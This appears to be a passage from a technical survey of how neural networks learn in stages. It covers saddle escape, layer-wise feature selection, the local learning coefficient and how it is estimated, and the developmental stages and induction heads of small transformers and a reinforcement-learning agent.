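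The effect was much stronger in practice. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST. After the network left the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers can have higher rank. In one example, the data are eight evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels. For a three-layer network, the best escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, but a direction with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. Bantzis and colleagues therefore conjecture that the quantity that increases from saddle to saddle is the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of values that can carry all the information the function needs at some intermediate point. Their proof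 doesn't extend past the first escape.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts. Their networks have a single output and a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh. The first r layers start at a small scale ε, and the others start at ordinary size. The escape time is proportional to

- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
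- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more

where Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ is the length of the vector of average products between the target and each input. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the time when r = 2, but multiplies it by 10 when r = 3 and by 100 when r = 4. The total number of layers affects only the constant in front.

Rawal and DeWeese tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They calculated Γ from the training data and set the constant using one run condition. The formula then closely predicted the escape times for other targets and initial scales, and it still worked under SGD.

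Suppose the target is the sum of two nonlinear features along perpendicular directions, with amplitudes 3 and 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Both features emerge together, unlike in the two-output linear example, where the mode of strength 3 came first. The network's overlaps with the two features stay close to a ratio of 3 to 1 throughout the escape. This happens because the network is almost linear near zero, and a linear function with one output can only grow along a single direction, E[yx]. The theory does not cover any order in which the network later learns the nonlinear parts.

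Features can also cancel in E[yx]. If two equally strong features point the same way and you rotate one of them by 170 degrees, Γ falls by a factor of about 11 and the plateau becomes about 11 times as long, even though neither feature has become weaker or more complex. If the target is only the product x₁x₂x₃, Γ is zero and the formula doesn't apply.

### Building features layer by layer

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, go beyond the first escape by making a stronger assumption. They give each layer much smaller initial weights than the layer before it, and train the layers one at a time, starting from the input. In this limit, the early training of a layer depends mainly on two averages over the training set:

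û = (1/n) Σ y z and C = (1/n) Σ y zzᵀ

where z is the output of the layer below and y is the label. The resulting algorithm replaces gradient descent with a calculation at each layer:

1. Calculate û and C from the current representation z.
2. Keep the direction û and the eigenvectors of C with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
3. Project z onto these directions, then apply random weights and a nonlinear function to get the next representation.
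4. Repeat for each layer, and fit a linear output at the end.

An eigenvector of C with a large eigenvalue gives a feature whose square correlates strongly with the label. For example, if the inputs are random ±1 values and the target is y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, then on average the only nonzero entries of C are those for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first layer therefore selects x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, x₃ + x₄ and x₃ − x₄. The nonlinear function allows the network to compute products from these features, since (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. The second layer can then use x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as single features, and the last term of the target is their product.

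If the target were x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, both û and C would be zero on average, and the first layer could not select any features. As in the staircase, each step depends on the lower ones, but here each step uses a layer. With a finite training set, random noise also gives C nonzero eigenvalues, so a feature becomes detectable only once there is enough data for its correlation to exceed the noise.

Dandi and colleagues compared the algorithm with layer-by-layer gradient descent on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The algorithm did better when training data and steps were scarce. They also report that the algorithm's features align with those that gradient descent finds early in training on real datasets. They offer the limit as a hypothesis about ordinary deep learning, and the evidence so far concerns early training. The limit can't explain why earlier layers would learn first, because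 the choice of initial weights already ensures that they do.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results assume small initial weights. Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus, as in the linear theory. Zhang and colleagues found that at intermediate scales, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. With very large random weights, the steps disappear. The network approaches the kernel regime, in which the neural tangent kernel stays almost fixed and training hardly changes the internal features.

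Small initial weights aren't strictly necessary for this pattern of plateaus and drops. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation. The loss dropped immediately, then went through the usual plateaus and drops. The pattern depended on whether the network started close to behaving like one with few units.

Replacing squared error with another loss makes little difference to the first escape. While the output is close to zero, training depends only on the slope of the loss there, so Bantzis and colleagues allow a general loss. Later steps are harder to extend to cross-entropy. If the active units can classify every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so those units never reach a finite minimum where training could pause until the next unit becomes active.

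Minibatch noise can't break the constraint that identical units stay identical, because every example gives them the same gradient. But units in a real network are only nearly identical, and the average gradient near a saddle is tiny, so noise could change when training leaves the saddle and in which direction. The leap results cover SGD only under restrictive conditions, and Rawal and DeWeese's tests suggest that the timing of the first escape holds under SGD. Neither shows what happens at later saddles in a deep network.

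Transformers are even further from what the theory covers. Researchers have worked out the order of learning only for attention models with a single layer and no softmax, and the proofs for deep networks leave out skip connections. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with skip connections might become more complex by using more layers as well as more units, but they haven't tested this.

The loss curves of large models also tend to be smooth. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may apply only in some regimes, but they cite work suggesting that many small transitions can add up to a smooth curve. If so, large models could learn features in a strict order even though their loss falls smoothly, as linear networks with many closely spaced modes do.

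## Measuring degeneracy with the local learning coefficient

Theories of stepwise learning measure complexity by modes in linear networks, kinks in ReLU networks, and frequencies in modular addition. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how degenerate the loss landscape is at a minimum, and it applies to any network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapted it from singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters can give the same function.

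### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

The loss w⁴ and a perfectly flat loss both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but we can distinguish them by volume. The interval around w = 0 in which the loss stays below a small tolerance ε has width 2√ε for the loss w² and 2ε^(1/4) for w⁴. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002 for w² and from 0.2 to 0.02 for w⁴. For a perfectly flat loss, it doesn't shrink.

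With many parameters, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings in a small ball around a minimum w* whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means more degeneracy. If m = 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits of information to specify parameters that good.

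Small cases show how λ differs from a count of parameters or of Hessian eigenvalues:

| Loss | λ | m | Half the number of parameters | Half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v², at the origin | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ½(1 − uv)², at any minimum | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate parameters, as in the third row, the coefficients add. The loss u²v² is zero along both axes. In the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the region where the loss is below ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

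The last row shows the two-parameter network from the first section. Its LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the sharpness at these points differs by a factor of fifty. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter the LLC. Such a change stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent. The rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness therefore does not apply to the LLC.

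In a regular model, different parameters give different functions, and the loss at a minimum curves upward in every direction. Every minimum then has λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Neural networks are far from regular. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with about 1.9 million parameters on MNIST and estimated its LLC at around 1,000, whereas d/2 is more than 900,000.

To calculate λ exactly, mathematicians change coordinates until the loss is a product of powers, u₁^(k₁)u₂^(k₂)…, multiplied by a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also gives the volume element a factor of u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives λ as the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m as the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at the same point. For example, substituting w₂ = r and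 w₁ = r²s turns the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ into r⁴(1 + s²) and the area element into r² ds dr, so λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

Suitable coordinates are hard to find for a real network, so exact LLCs are known only for special cases. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied one such case, two-layer networks whose units square their input, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. With d inputs, p outputs and K active units in general position, the LLC is λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, until K is so large that the units become redundant. Each unit has d + p weights, one of which is redundant because of rescaling. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, each extra unit adds 7 to the LLC. In this architecture, a function that needs more units has a larger LLC.

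### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory concerns Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of following one path through them. Bayesian learning starts with a prior distribution and, after n examples, multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct answers. Rescaling the results so that the probabilities total 1 gives the posterior distribution.

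The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Watanabe's formula for a region around a minimum w* is

F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n

plus smaller terms. The first term measures how well the region fits the data. The second follows from the volume law. A setting keeps much of its weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Such settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

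The two terms grow at different rates, which can make the posterior jump. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 50. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about n = 42,600. With 10,000 examples, A has a free energy of 1,092 and B of 1,361, so nearly all the probability is in A. With 100,000 examples, the values are 10,115 and 9,576, and nearly all of it is in B. The change is abrupt. A thousand examples before the crossing, the posterior favours A by several thousand to one, and a thousand after it, it favours B by about as much. (The smaller terms would shift the crossing point somewhat.)

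The LLC also controls generalisation in this setting. Levine reports that when a model can represent the truth exactly, its expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. This makes precise the idea that flat minima generalise better, but it applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, not to a single trained network.

The theorem also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. The kink in a ReLU can violate this condition. Another condition limits how much the loss varies between examples, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfies it.

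### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

The formula describes how the posterior changes with dataset size, not training time. Gradient descent usually trains on a fixed dataset and follows a single path, so applying the formula to training means treating later checkpoints like posteriors with more data. Hoogland and colleagues, who use LLC curves to divide the training of small transformers into stages, call this an analogy.

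The most direct evidence for the analogy comes from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which studied a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is nonzero at a time. The weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and the gradient is zero when the arrows in use form a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves one input out, has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias), and each adds 0.5 to the LLC.

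The free energy formula predicts that the posterior favours the pentagon when data is scarce and the hexagon when there is more. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that it switches from one to the other. When they trained the network with SGD, the same polygons appeared at the plateaus in the loss, and each drop came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They conjecture that a jump in the Bayesian posterior underlies every sudden change of this kind in SGD.

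Another argument for the analogy is that noisy SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate sampling from a version of the posterior. Cullen and colleagues rely on this, but they object to equating the amount of data with training time. They argue that the LLC determines which of two basins a Bayesian learner would prefer, while the optimiser determines when, if ever, the network moves between them. They apply this to delayed generalisation, in which a network that already fits its training data moves to a basin with a lower LLC. If two basins fit equally well, the free energy formula always favours the one with the lower LLC, so it can't explain the delay.

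Bayesian learning and gradient descent can also acquire features in different orders. Suppose two features of a linear network add the same amount to λ, and the prior favours neither. The first has a final strength of 4 and an input variance of 0.1, and the second has a final strength of 1 and an input variance of 1. Learning the first lowers the loss by ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8, and learning the second lowers it by 0.5. The free energy depends on these reductions, so the posterior should adopt the first feature with less data. Gradient descent from small, equal weights learns the second feature first because its weights grow faster, at an early rate of 2 compared with 0.8 for the first.

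Many plateaus are at saddle points, where the LLC is undefined. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions, so the volume of settings with a loss below L(w*) + ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine poses the choice of a replacement as an open problem and suggests one candidate, the exponent for the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. In the two-parameter network, the loss near the origin is about ½ − uv, so this volume is the area where |uv| is below ε, which has an exponent of 1. At the minima the exponent is 1/2. This candidate therefore falls as the loss falls, whereas in an ascending staircase it would rise.

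Even in Bayesian learning, a preference for a small LLC isn't necessarily a preference for simple functions. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is correct, the minimum is at w = 1 and its LLC is 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss rises like w¹⁶ and the LLC is only 1/16. The LLC measures how hard it is for a particular model to implement a function, so citing it as the whole explanation of simplicity bias would be circular. Lau and colleagues suspect that a low LLC corresponds more closely to simplicity in real networks than in this example, but they haven't shown it.

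### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the parameters wander around a checkpoint:

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and set β = 1/log n, where n is the size of the dataset.
2. Draw a minibatch, calculate its gradient ∇L_B, and move by Δw = (α/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √α ξ. Here α is the step size, ξ is random Gaussian noise, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint.
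3. Repeat for thousands of steps. Discard the early ones, until the loss stops rising, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss − L_n(w*))

If the steps are small enough, the random walk visits each setting w with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)), apart from the effect of the pull. Under this distribution, the average of nβL_n(w) is exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and exactly 1/4 for w⁴, which are the correct coefficients. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,686, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of 8.7, and small errors in the measured loss can change the estimate substantially.

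### Checks against exact values

Deep linear networks provide the best test, because Miki Aoyagi has derived their coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched the exact values. This was true whether Lau and colleagues started from the true parameters or from ones SGD had found. In a small ReLU network, their minibatch sampler also agreed with a slower method that uses the full dataset at each step and corrects for numerical error.

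These tests leave some doubt about how accurate the estimates are for other networks. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size of linear network, and their general advice on settings comes mostly from those same networks. The agreement between the two samplers suggests that minibatches introduced little error in that case, but there was no exact value to check either sampler against.

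When the exact LLC is unknown, an upper bound can still expose some wrong estimates. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth nonlinear functions such as swish, which resembles a rounded ReLU. One example is a network with one input, three swish units, one output and no biases, where the correct output is always zero. When all six weights are zero, the bound is 1, compared with a d/2 of 3, so an LLC estimate of 2 at that point would be wrong.

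### Errors from the sampler and the checkpoint

If the step size is too small, the parameters don't move far enough and the estimate is too low. Too large a step size causes numerical errors that make the estimate too high, or it makes the run diverge.

The pull γ also has to suit the landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets it so that the samples cover the basin around the checkpoint but don't reach neighbouring minima. If the pull is too strong, directions with low curvature add too little to the estimate. A direction with curvature k adds ½ · nβk/(nβk + γ) instead of ½. With nβ = 8,686 and k = 0.01, that is 0.49 when γ is 1 but only 0.23 when γ is 100. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates made with the same settings, rather than treating a single estimate as the true LLC.

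A weak pull toward the checkpoint can make the estimate negative when the checkpoint isn't a minimum, which is usual in the middle of training. The sampler slides downhill, so the average loss can fall below the starting loss. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect on a slope with no curvature. If the gradient has length g and the pull has strength γ, the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. With nβ = 8,686 and a gradient length of 0.001, that is −75 when γ is 1 and −0.75 when γ is 100. A stronger pull reduces this error, but it also makes the estimate less sensitive to the curvature it is supposed to measure.

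An alternative estimator doesn't use the starting loss. At a minimum of the loss, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss across the samples also approaches λ, as Imai proved in 2019. For the loss w², this product is exactly 1/2. However, the measured variance also includes minibatch noise. If each sampled parameter setting is evaluated on a different minibatch, the measured losses would vary even if the parameters stayed the same, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies this variation.

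Cai corrects the variance between sampled settings by evaluating each setting on several independent minibatches. Results for the same setting differ only because of noise, so their spread gives an estimate of how much to subtract. Cai proved that, for any given set of sampled settings, the corrected variance is right on average.

In five small networks trained on MNIST, noise made up an estimated 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data). This noise alone was enough to hide a turning point in these networks. The uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, while the corrected one fell until the middle of training and then rose. Cai repeated the measurement at four strengths of the pull and found an early drop and a late rise in 19 of 20 cases.

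The correction doesn't remove errors in where the sampler goes, such as those from large steps or noisy gradients, or the effect of a slope. On a plain slope, the variance method gives +(nβg)²/γ, the same size as the error in the original method but with the opposite sign. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the slope problem by measuring a different volume, that of the nearby settings whose predictions stay close to the checkpoint's. The difference in predictions is smallest at the checkpoint itself, even when the checkpoint is halfway down a slope, and a few samples give a reasonable estimate. But this volume measures how easily the network's behaviour changes, not how easily its loss changes.

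## Stages of development in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the training of two small transformers and used the curves to divide each run into stages. Most of these checkpoints were probably not minima, so the estimates needed a strong pull towards the checkpoint to be stable, and changes in the estimates are more informative than their absolute values.

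One of the transformers is a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It has two attention layers but not the fully connected layers that transformers usually have between them. The other transformer has about 50,000 parameters and learns to solve small regression problems from examples in its input.

### Stage boundaries in the language model

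Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope came closest to zero. The idea comes from Bayesian posteriors, which can jump during learning, and the LLC should hold steady between jumps. Using the logarithm makes late plateaus harder to find. For example, if the LLC rises by 1 every 1,000 steps, the slope is 1 at step 1,000 but 10 at step 10,000.

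This gave five stages for the language model:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model acquires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigrams |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer phrases, use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing identified |

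More than half of the total fall in the loss happens in LM1, which takes up less than 2 per cent of the training steps. In this stage the model learns bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the bigram frequencies in the data and found the closest match around the end of LM1, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value.

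In LM2 the model began to use the positional embeddings, vectors that encode where each token is in the text. Setting them to zero now raised the test loss. The model also became much better at predicting the last token of common three- and four-token phrases, compared with tokens at the same position in ordinary text.

Hoogland and colleagues found nothing that distinguishes stage LM5, yet the loss fell almost as much during it as during LM4. Their measurements therefore miss much of what the model learned late in training.

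### How induction heads form

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies information from the positions that match best. Suppose the text so far is "A B C A". To predict that B comes next, a head at the second A has to attend to the first B, because that is the token that followed A before. But in the first layer, the key at the first B contains information about B and its position, and nothing about the A before it. Two heads in successive layers solve this problem:

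1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The first B is now marked as having come after an A.
2. An induction head in the second layer, at the second A, attends to positions marked as coming after an A. It finds the first B and raises the probability that B comes next.

This works even if A and B have never appeared together in the training data, so the model isn't recalling a memorised phrase. It is a form of in-context learning, using earlier parts of the input to make better predictions. Olsson and others (2022) measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. The more negative the score, the more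 the model benefits from the additional text.

In Hoogland and colleagues' model, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. Two second-layer heads became induction heads during LM4, and the in-context learning score fell as they formed. The heads that would form this circuit had already started to read from and write to the same part of the activations in LM2, before any sign of the circuit appeared in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

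Induction heads form late at least partly because they depend on a previous-token head, much as the later terms of a staircase function depend on the earlier ones. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Olsson and others removed this dependence by changing the architecture so that each key also included information from the previous token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

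### A regression model whose LLC falls

For the regression model, each input sequence has its own hidden vector t of random numbers. The sequence lists pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise, and the model has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Since t is zero on average, the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs is always 0.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changes |
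|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predictions shrink towards 0 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | more weights go to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing identified |

Both transformers therefore started with the best prediction they could make from the current token alone, and learned to use the context afterwards.

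During LR3 and LR4, the loss on typical sequences kept falling slightly, but the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier increase. The model also became worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs, such as those with more than three times the usual variance. Over the same period, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. These weights multiply the activations, so when one is zero, parameters that affect the output only through it no longer matter. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. They don't know what causes the smaller fall in LM3, but suggest it may involve interactions between heads.

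Theories of saddle-to-saddle dynamics don't predict these falls, because in those theories the network becomes more complex at each step. The free energy formula allows them, since a lower LLC reduces the free energy. But the state at the end of LR4 has a lower loss and a lower LLC than the state at the end of LR2. The later state therefore has lower free energy at every dataset size, so the formula doesn't explain why the model passes through the earlier state first.

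Training runs from other random seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries don't depend on one particular starting point. Hessian-based measurements didn't show clear boundaries in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues describe the two models as case studies and don't claim that transformers with other architectures or data go through the same stages.

### Essential dynamics

Researchers can also look for stages in a model's outputs, using a method called essential dynamics. They run every checkpoint on the same inputs, join each checkpoint's outputs into one vector, and apply PCA to these vectors. The first few components capture the main ways the outputs change over training. A sharp turn in the checkpoints' path through these components suggests that one kind of change has ended and another has begun.

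The linear network with two modes is a simple example. If we use the learned strengths of the two modes as its outputs, the path runs almost straight from (0, 0) to (3, 0), then almost straight to (3, 1). The corner at (3, 0) is the second saddle.

Essential dynamics uses the model's outputs, so it is unaffected by movement along the symmetries of the loss landscape. It also cannot detect any reorganisation of the parameters that leaves the outputs the same, which an LLC estimate might detect. Like other PCA plots, it can show turns where there are no stages. Even a random walk produces a smooth bend, so a single bend is weak evidence for a stage boundary.

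### The LLC of a single head

The LLC of a whole model doesn't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, refined the measure in two ways. The weight-refined LLC lets only the weights of one component vary. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as code, instead of the training data. The two can be combined.

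The refined LLCs of a model's parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-parameter network, the LLC is 1/2 if only u can vary and 1/2 if only v can vary. It is also 1/2 when both can vary, because u and v can change together along the valley without changing the loss. Measuring one head at a time therefore misses any degeneracy that involves several heads.

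Wang and colleagues applied these measures to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' weight-refined LLC curves were similar early in training and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head the team had identified from attention patterns and the effect of removing each head. In the second layer, heads with low values followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with high values had memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them.

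Two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one had a much higher value when the LLC was measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in the kinds of repetition found in code. To test this, they removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. When they removed the head with the higher value on code, these predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters.

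The same measurements led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. A single attention head can predict some simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers working together. The researchers expected this coordination to appear around LM3, when the two-layer model stops behaving like a one-layer model, and to replace some of what the heads had learned about simpler multigrams. They found evidence for this multigram circuit by measuring data-refined LLCs on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, and other interpretability methods supported that evidence. If the circuit does form in LM3, that stage involves more than previous-token heads.

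Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the individual refined values are accurate, but think the ranking of the heads is probably right.

### Training examples whose influence changes

If a model learns in stages, the same training example may have different effects at different times. The influence of example i on example j is the change in the loss on j when i gets slightly more weight in training. The classical formula for influence requires inverting the Hessian, which is impossible at a degenerate minimum.

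Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a Bayesian version of influence functions that avoids inverting the Hessian. They sample parameters near a checkpoint, as in LLC estimation, and record the losses on examples i and j for each sample. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to i lowers the loss on j.

Suppose that during a transition the posterior has probability π in an old region and 1 − π in a new one. If the average losses on i and j differ between the regions by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the transition adds

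π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

to the covariance of the two losses. With Δᵢ = 2 and Δⱼ = 1, this is 0.02 when π is 0.99, 0.18 when π is 0.9, and 0.5 when π is 0.5. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak is largest for the examples whose losses change most. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ have opposite signs, the transition can also reverse the direction of the influence.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving more weight to the dog example helped it learn about sparrows. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same change made its predictions about sparrows worse. Retraining the network without the dog example gave a similar pattern.

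They also removed examples for only a short period of training. This affected the loss most when the examples' estimated influence was at its peak. The result is direct evidence that the timing of an example matters, although it comes from a network where researchers can already calculate the order of learning. In language models, Lee and colleagues report sudden changes in influence between tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters and repeated patterns, at times that match known stages.

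### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with the regret, the average reward of an optimal policy minus that of the current one. The theorem applies, for example, when actions have predictable results and the model can represent an optimal policy. It suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and that the LLC should rise at each transition.

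They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. Many runs went through three phases:

| Phase | Policy | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 |
| 2 | take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 |
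| 3 | take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 |

At each transition, the regret fell sharply while the LLC, averaged over 25 runs, rose. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to find the stages, whereas Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the model's behaviour and then measured the LLC. Their reinforcement learning result is therefore a better test of whether behaviour and the LLC change together.

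The 25 runs are weaker evidence of how common stages are, because Elliott and colleagues chose settings that maximised the proportion of runs with two transitions. When they placed the cheese at random more often, or made delayed rewards count for more, some or all runs skipped the second phase. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, nothing favours the corner and the first two phases don't appear. The training environment therefore helps determine which stages exist.

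The estimated LLC also drifted downwards late in the third phase of every run, while the policy hardly changed. This resembles LR3 and LR4, and suggests that training can keep simplifying how a network implements a behaviour after the behaviour has settled.

### Whether the stages are separate

Changes within a network can overlap even when its LLC curve has clear boundaries. The parts of the induction circuit began to connect in LM2, and the previous-token heads developed through LM3 and LM4. Wang and colleagues found that the two induction heads began to contribute to in-context learning at different times. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and others (2024) in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement.

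A plateau in the LLC could also result from two changes cancelling out. If one head's development raises the LLC by 5 while a change elsewhere lowers it by 5, the total stays flat even though the network is changing quickly. In LM3, the estimated LLC changed by only 1.57 while previous-token heads were forming.

Hoogland and colleagues call their stages approximate and expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual. They argue that the boundaries are still useful because they line up with changes in structure and behaviour. Refined LLCs partly address the problem of cancellation by giving each head its own curve. But curves that rise at different times fit overlapping processes at least as well as distinct stages for the whole model.

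The LLC and the model's structure can change together without either causing the other, because both depend on the same parameters and any large change in the network could affect both. A stronger test would change the landscape's degeneracy while keeping the data and the available functions the same. The comparison between one-layer and two-layer linear networks comes close to this. Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal test in transformers to future work. Olsson and others' experiment with modified keys doesn't provide one, because the modification changed what the model could compute as well as its loss landscape.

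Barez and colleagues also describe the evidence for the LLC as "largely retrospective". After training, researchers find a change in the LLC and match it to something the model learned, and nobody has yet shown that the LLC can be used to predict a transition before it happens. Some predictions have succeeded. Elliott and colleagues' theory implied that the LLC would rise at transitions, and Wang and colleagues used a refined LLC to predict which induction head specialised in code, but neither predicted when a change would occur.

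A different advantage, according to Hoogland and colleagues, is that the LLC can detect changes researchers didn't know to look for. An induction score can only find induction heads. Researchers can use an unexplained rise in the LLC to choose which checkpoints to examine, although they still have to work out what changed.

### What larger models show

Induction heads also form in larger language models. In the models that Olsson and others studied, these heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, along with a sharp improvement in in-context learning and a small bump in the loss. It is less certain whether the LLC would divide the training of such models into clear stages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to be separated by plateaus in the LLC. Many smaller changes could overlap and produce a smooth curve.

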